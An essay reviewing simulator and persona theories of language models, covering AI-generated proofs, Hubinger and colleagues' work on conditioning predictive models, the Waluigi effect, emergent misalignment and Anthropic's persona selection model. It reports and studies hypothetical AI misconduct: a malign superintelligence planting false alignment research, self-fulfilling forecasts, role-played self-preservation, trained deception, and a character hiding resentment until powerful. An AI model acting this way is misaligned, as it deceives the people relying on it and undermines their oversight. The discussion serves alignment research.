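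Together, these studies make it likely that much of what reinforcement learning appears to teach, though not necessarily all of it, comes from the prediction stage. Donoway and colleagues measured how easily one can reach the performance of ordinary fine-tuning, but a much longer training run might teach skills that no small adjustment can. Training can also build on itself, because once a model reliably solves easy problems, it can earn rewards on harder ones that it would almost never have solved before.

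### Proofs that nobody had written

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many other results. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Under the hypothesis, faster methods could exist, but their exponent would always grow in proportion to n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than n and which also counts the solutions.

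No author in the training data could have supplied this answer, so it meets the hardest of Cunningham's four standards, which is to beat whoever answers a question best. It is still a discovery even though it has no practical use so far, at least in OpenAI's version. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

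Anthropic discloses that an internal research version of Claude found the core of the paper's algorithm on October 16, with no human input, while generating 14 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The disclosure doesn't describe how the model was trained, or how it divided those tokens between separate attempts and one long line of reasoning. The division matters because a system that makes thousands of attempts and checks each one needs much less skill per attempt than one that reasons straight to the answer.

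The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved a person throughout. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code proves the hypothesis as mathematicians state it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled without errors and that independently written checking programs accepted the proof.

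*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the collaboration. Alpöge had the idea of combining two lines of thought that had worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He highlights Claude's suggestion to chain together √X steps called theta lifts, where X is the length of the sum under study, and expects it to astonish other mathematicians. By his account, he and Claude both contributed decisive ideas.

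Claude had previously attempted to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model, asked to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, had failed to prove it but had raised the share of zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The model drew on decades of research by mathematicians. The later proof took months of repeated work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites *Quanta Magazine*, which contrasted that effort with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

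The 3-SAT algorithm took millions of tokens, and the Riemann proof also took a mathematician's guidance, so neither resembles the commenter's idea of getting a proof from a base model by announcing that a verified one follows. The results refute the view that a system built on human text can't surpass people. They don't show whether prediction alone would have been enough, because the published accounts don't separate what Claude learned by predicting text from what it learned in later training. Anthropic could test this by giving the base model behind the 3-SAT result the same problem and the same 14 million tokens, with a proof checker to identify any success. Failure would be some evidence that later training had supplied a necessary skill, although a base model might also fail because it drifted off the problem and wasted most of its tokens.

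## How alignment researchers have used the idea

When a prompt calls for work that no person could do, the most likely author may be an AI. This was a problem for the first detailed plan for using powerful simulators safely. Later researchers faced it in another form, because the character people now talk to every day is itself an AI.

### Prompting for trustworthy people

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, looked for a way to get useful work out of a powerful predictor even without a method for extracting all its knowledge. They think janus's prediction orthogonality thesis is basically right. They compare the training data to footage from a camera, which stands for the whole process that turns events in the world into web pages and web pages into training text. A prompt is a piece of footage, and the model predicts what else the camera would record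 in a world where that footage exists. A user therefore can't directly tell the model that something is true. For example, a prompt stating that a paper solves a problem establishes only that somebody wrote that statement.

They propose prompting a model for the most useful text that people might write, and their main example is AI safety research. When they gave a version of GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, the Alignment Research Center, it wrote an introduction that promised one. They couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution or just the sort of claim that might appear in such a report.

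Asking a language model for research from the future might produce more, but GPT-3.5 showed signs of treating text from the future as fake. It often classified newspaper excerpts dated after 2022 as inauthentic, even when it had classified the same excerpts as authentic under earlier dates.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was probably the work of exceptional human players. By 2022, a strong enough game was almost certainly the work of a computer. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same to happen with research papers and everything else that AI learns to do well, especially as AI-written text fills more of the training data. In one of their samples, GPT-3.5 wrote an article about the future of AI and ended it by stating that an AI writer had written it. (OpenAI had already fine-tuned this model, which may have biased it towards describing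 itself as an AI.)

The danger comes from AI authors who mean harm. A malign superintelligence might publish a false solution to the alignment problem in order to manipulate whoever reads it. If it could make any text appear that it wanted people to see, then the odds on who wrote a given text are roughly:

P(malign AI wrote it) / P(people wrote it) ≈ P(malign AI exists) / P(people would write it)

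Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to such an AI already existing. If people had a 1 in 100 chance of writing a certain good paper this year, they are about 100 times as likely as the AI to have written it. If they had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of writing a full solution to alignment, the AI is about 100 times as likely as they are to have written it. The more impressive the text in the prompt, the more the odds favour the AI, which is the wrong author.

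A model could predict what a malign superintelligence would write even if it has never read anything by one, as long as it assigns some probability to one existing. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent itself. Nobody should trust a person who is doing their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write, and Hubinger and colleagues think a few hundred such people could threaten humanity's survival.

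The argument depends on the model being good at inferring where its prompt came from. A cruder model might continue the prompt as if it were a joke or fiction, and the result would be useless rather than dangerous.

Most of the remedies are meant to make a human author more likely. The prompt could describe a world where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or even one where a nuclear war has set civilisation back but left enough safety researchers alive to continue their work. However, no story about the future can lower the probability that a malign AI already exists. A developer could lower it by training only on older text, but the model would then miss everything written since. Removing AI-written text from the training data might teach the model never to predict an AI author, but some would remain, and a superintelligence could also get people to write what it wanted.

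Splitting a project into many modest requests keeps each one plausible, but only if the user doesn't feed the results back in, because a year's research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year. If each request independently has a probability p of producing a malign author, the user should expect to encounter one after about 1/p requests. Hubinger and colleagues also considered accepting only proofs that a computer can check. They rejected this as a general answer because, outside mathematics, almost nothing one would want from a powerful AI comes in that form.

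The last remedy is to ask for less capability. They think prompting without special care stops being safe at about the level of a median person. With care, it might safely produce whatever the most capable conceivable person or group of people could write, a level they label "max human". This would include some slightly superhuman work on individual tasks, since a long research project by many talented people could be simulated in a short time. They consider anything beyond the reach of any conceivable human society "essentially impossible to get safely" by this method. This limit applies to safe prompting, not to what the network can do. It leaves little room for a superhuman character, because a prompt that makes the character's ability believable also makes it believable that the character is an AI.

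### Whether simulators are safe to scale

Habryka reports that some people concluded from "Simulators" that companies can safely make language models as large as they like. They reasoned that a model only simulates the process that produced its data, so a larger model would only simulate that process more faithfully. Habryka calls this inference unwarranted.

"Simulators" doesn't support the claim that scaling language models is safe because they have no goals of their own. A network without goals can still generate a character with terrible ones, and a more powerful network can make that character more capable. janus's argument also depends on inner alignment, which scaling doesn't guarantee.

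A model that only predicts could still cause trouble once people act on its predictions. janus argued that a text predictor gains nothing by steering events, because in training its predictions never change the text that follows. Hubinger and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, training never penalises a model for taking its own influence into account. In their example, a model forecasts share prices for investors who trade on its predictions, so a forecast of a crash could cause a sell-off and come true. A model that looked for self-fulfilling forecasts would be choosing among futures, and it would favour predictable ones. These are not generally good for people. For example, a future in which people have died is easier to predict than one in which they are alive.

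Shah, who defended much of "Simulators", thinks there is some chance that an enormously larger base model, which he calls GPT-1000, would cause a catastrophe, because malign minds might be part of the model's best explanation of its data. He thought that nostalgebraist wasn't worried about this at all, and he considered their disagreement reasonable. The disagreement remains hard to test because it concerns a model far beyond any that people have examined as a pure predictor.

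### The assistant as a character

Hubinger and colleagues advised against asking a predictor to predict an AI. Every chatbot does something like this, since it continues a conversation between a user and an AI assistant. Several writers therefore shifted their attention from simulated researchers to the assistant.

In March 2023, Cleo Nardo described the "Waluigi effect" on LessWrong, naming it after Luigi's villainous counterpart in Nintendo's games. Nardo argued that describing an honest, polite assistant also makes its opposite easier to produce, because stories are full of polite people who turn out to be villains. Either character might give a polite answer, but only the villain would give a cruel one, so a conversation can switch to the villain but rarely back. The post used this to explain why a well-behaved chatbot might suddenly turn hostile. But a one-way switch doesn't make the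 villain inevitable. If a calibrated model starts with a 5% probability that the assistant is a villain in disguise, and nothing the user writes changes this, the villain will emerge in at most 5% of conversations, however long they last.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds brought the idea to a scientific audience with "Role play with large language models", which *Nature* published in 2023. They illustrated it with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers questions about it, but if the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits all the earlier replies, because it never settled on one. They suggested that a chatbot likewise maintains a range of characters consistent with the conversation so far. They also warned that a chatbot that is only role-playing self-preservation can do real harm if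 it has access to email or a bank account.

Nostalgebraist's essay "The void" (2025) is about where the assistant character came from. When Anthropic's researchers first prompted a base model to play a helpful, honest and harmless AI in 2021, no such AI existed, so the training text contained almost nothing about what one would be like inside. Nostalgebraist argued that developers never properly filled this gap, and that later models filled it from their training text, which included transcripts of earlier chatbots and a great deal of writing by safety researchers about AI systems that deceive their makers.

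### Anthropic's persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave the most developed version of this account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They claim no originality for it and credit janus, Hubinger, Shanahan and nostalgebraist, among others. They argue that next-token prediction teaches a network to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. In their view, post-training then refines one of these personas, which they call the Assistant, and users of a chatbot are mainly dealing with this character.

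Some alignment researchers treat post-training as evidence about who the Assistant is. Each training example raises the probability of the characters who would have given that answer and lowers the probability of the rest. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit starts to behave badly in general. In the best-known case, researchers trained a model to put security flaws into code without telling the user, and it began to say it wanted to harm people or take over the world. The table uses invented numbers to show how one such example could change the probabilities.

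| The Assistant is | Probability before | Chance of adding the flaw | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| competent and honest | 90% | 0.1% | 9% |
| careless | 9% | 5% | 43% |
| malicious | 1% | 50% | 48% |

If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a security class, all three characters would write it, so the example is almost no evidence of which one the Assistant is. Models trained with such requests in the prompt indeed don't become broadly misaligned. The same reasoning applies to a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. It went on to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, saying, for instance, that the United States has 38 states.

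One commenter objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite result. Careless programmers write most insecure code, so if the model had stayed friendly, the theory would have seemed to explain that too. The table partly supports this objection. If a malicious assistant adds the flaw only 5% of the time, its final probability is about 8% instead of 48%, and nobody has measured the true rate. A researcher who helped develop the theory replied that the flaws in the training examples look too gratuitous to be ordinary accidents, and that the theory needs to explain only a rise in malice from a very low level, since even these models are seldom malicious. The bird names are harder to explain away. Still, the commenter was right that predictions made in advance would be stronger evidence than explanations after the fact.

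Other evidence comes from inside the networks and doesn't depend on guesses about programmers. Researchers can break a network's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to occur with a particular concept. In a version of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned, one feature controlled the bad behaviour more than any other, and it was also active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Another group found a direction in several models' internal activity that corresponds to being an AI assistant. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers can detect emotional content in a base model's activity as well as in the assistant version's.

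These findings make it unlikely that post-training builds the Assistant from nothing, but they don't show that the Assistant accounts for everything the system does, because a network could reuse old concepts for new purposes. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that features left over from the prediction stage may be easier to recognise than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

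Marks and colleagues' main practical advice is to give models better AI role models. Much fiction about AI features machines like HAL 9000, and assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world and make paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI risk. Developers could write stories about AIs that behave admirably and add them to the training text. In one experiment they cite, adding descriptions of good AI behaviour at the prediction stage made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of bad behaviour made it behave worse. They think such stories matter most for traits that few human characters have, such as comfort with being switched off. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises a related worry, that post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many people's personas and so may give it values nobody intended.

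### Who is in charge

If the Assistant explains all of a system's behaviour, making the system safe means giving one character good intentions. Marks and colleagues don't know whether the Assistant explains all of it, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network has no aims of its own and runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program. This is closest to janus's picture of the model as a law of physics. At the other end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature from horror fiction that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off to pursue goals nobody understands.

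In between, post-training might produce a simple mechanism that chooses which character appears. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play a character who lies, or it could learn to switch from a well-informed character to one whose knowledge stops in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user gets a false impression although neither character is lying, and a search for signs of a dishonest character might find nothing.

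Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences show up in text that isn't the Assistant's. They wrote a message in which a user offers to flip a coin to choose a task. Heads means working out the chance of rolling a 7 with two dice, and tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 variants, while the base model typically gave each outcome about an even chance.

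A pure predictor has no reason to predict that the coin will favour the dice problem, so post-training had changed more than what the Assistant says. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired the preference. On the operating-system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes. Or the network may have learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would like. The test doesn't distinguish between these. But when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model might. If a shoggoth with its own plans were in charge, one might expect that text to show some trace of them.

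Later work on identity also found that the Assistant has a special status among the characters a model can produce. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models, unlike base models, can recognise when they are producing their own text. It concludes that if such a model has a self, that self is the Assistant. A prompt can still change how a model describes itself. In experiments from *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, models given self-contradictory identities often preferred to keep them when offered coherent ones, though the effect was weaker in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. So a model's preference for an identity is poor evidence that the identity is coherent. *are we aligning the model or just its mask* applies the persona account to three common alignment techniques and finds that how well each works depends on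 how much of the model's behaviour the persona explains, which is not yet known.

### A superhuman assistant

Marks and colleagues write that their theory predicts "human-like intentions", while the network's abilities limit how well the Assistant can carry them out. They use this to explain odd mistakes, such as an assistant that can do advanced mathematics but states that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. They don't apply it to superhuman ability, but the same reasoning seems to work there too. If the network can do something that no person can, the Assistant can do it too, and may still want the sorts of things a person would want. The theory also allows post-training to add skills. For example, no character in the training text knew how to use Anthropic's format for calling software tools, but according to the theory, the network learns that the Assistant knows it.

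On this inference, a superhuman character requires only a familiar personality and a network with enough skill from any source. The training text doesn't need to include a superhuman author. That would be partly reassuring, since Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from recognisable traits like ambition, paranoia or resentment, and researchers know how to look for these. But an ambitious character with superhuman skill would still be very dangerous.

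The inference depends on the persona theory, and Marks and colleagues doubt that it will hold indefinitely. Programs have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to learn from, so their skill at pursuing a goal can't have come from a human persona. The theory should work better when post-training adds less to a model, and the evidence on how much it adds is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite a finding that models struggle to learn unfamiliar ciphers, but also one by Donoway and colleagues that small models seemed to learn hard chess puzzles from scratch. Companies greatly expanded post-training during 2025, and Marks and colleagues didn't notice the theory getting worse at predicting what assistants do. They think the theory could plausibly either stay useful or stop being useful.

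Training might also change the Assistant itself until it no longer resembles anyone. A commenter pointed to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about the near future of AI, in which reinforcement learning on long tasks gradually changes what an assistant means by "honest", so that honesty stops interfering with finishing the task. The character changes but stays in control, rather than being replaced by a shoggoth.

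*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the plan fails even if the persona theory is roughly true. The training text contains no real superintelligence, so a model that reinforcement learning makes superintelligent has to extrapolate how the Assistant would behave. It will face choices that involve concepts no person has had, and a kind person's habits don't determine what it should choose. People who became wiser over centuries would revise their values as they learned, but a model that practises mathematics and programming for rewards develops differently, and the post argues that there is no reason to expect it to end up with the same values.

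One reply was that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no benevolent superintelligence to copy either, so the comparison should be with a specific method of enhancement, not an ideal one. Another commenter expected the Assistant's motives to persist as its abilities grew, because a model wouldn't suddenly detect that it was superintelligent and start guessing how to act, but worried more about a character that had always resented its work and hid its resentment until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. A third suggested building trustworthy AI safety researchers of about human ability instead of trying to align a superintelligence directly. Hubinger and colleagues had hoped to get something close to this by simulating people.
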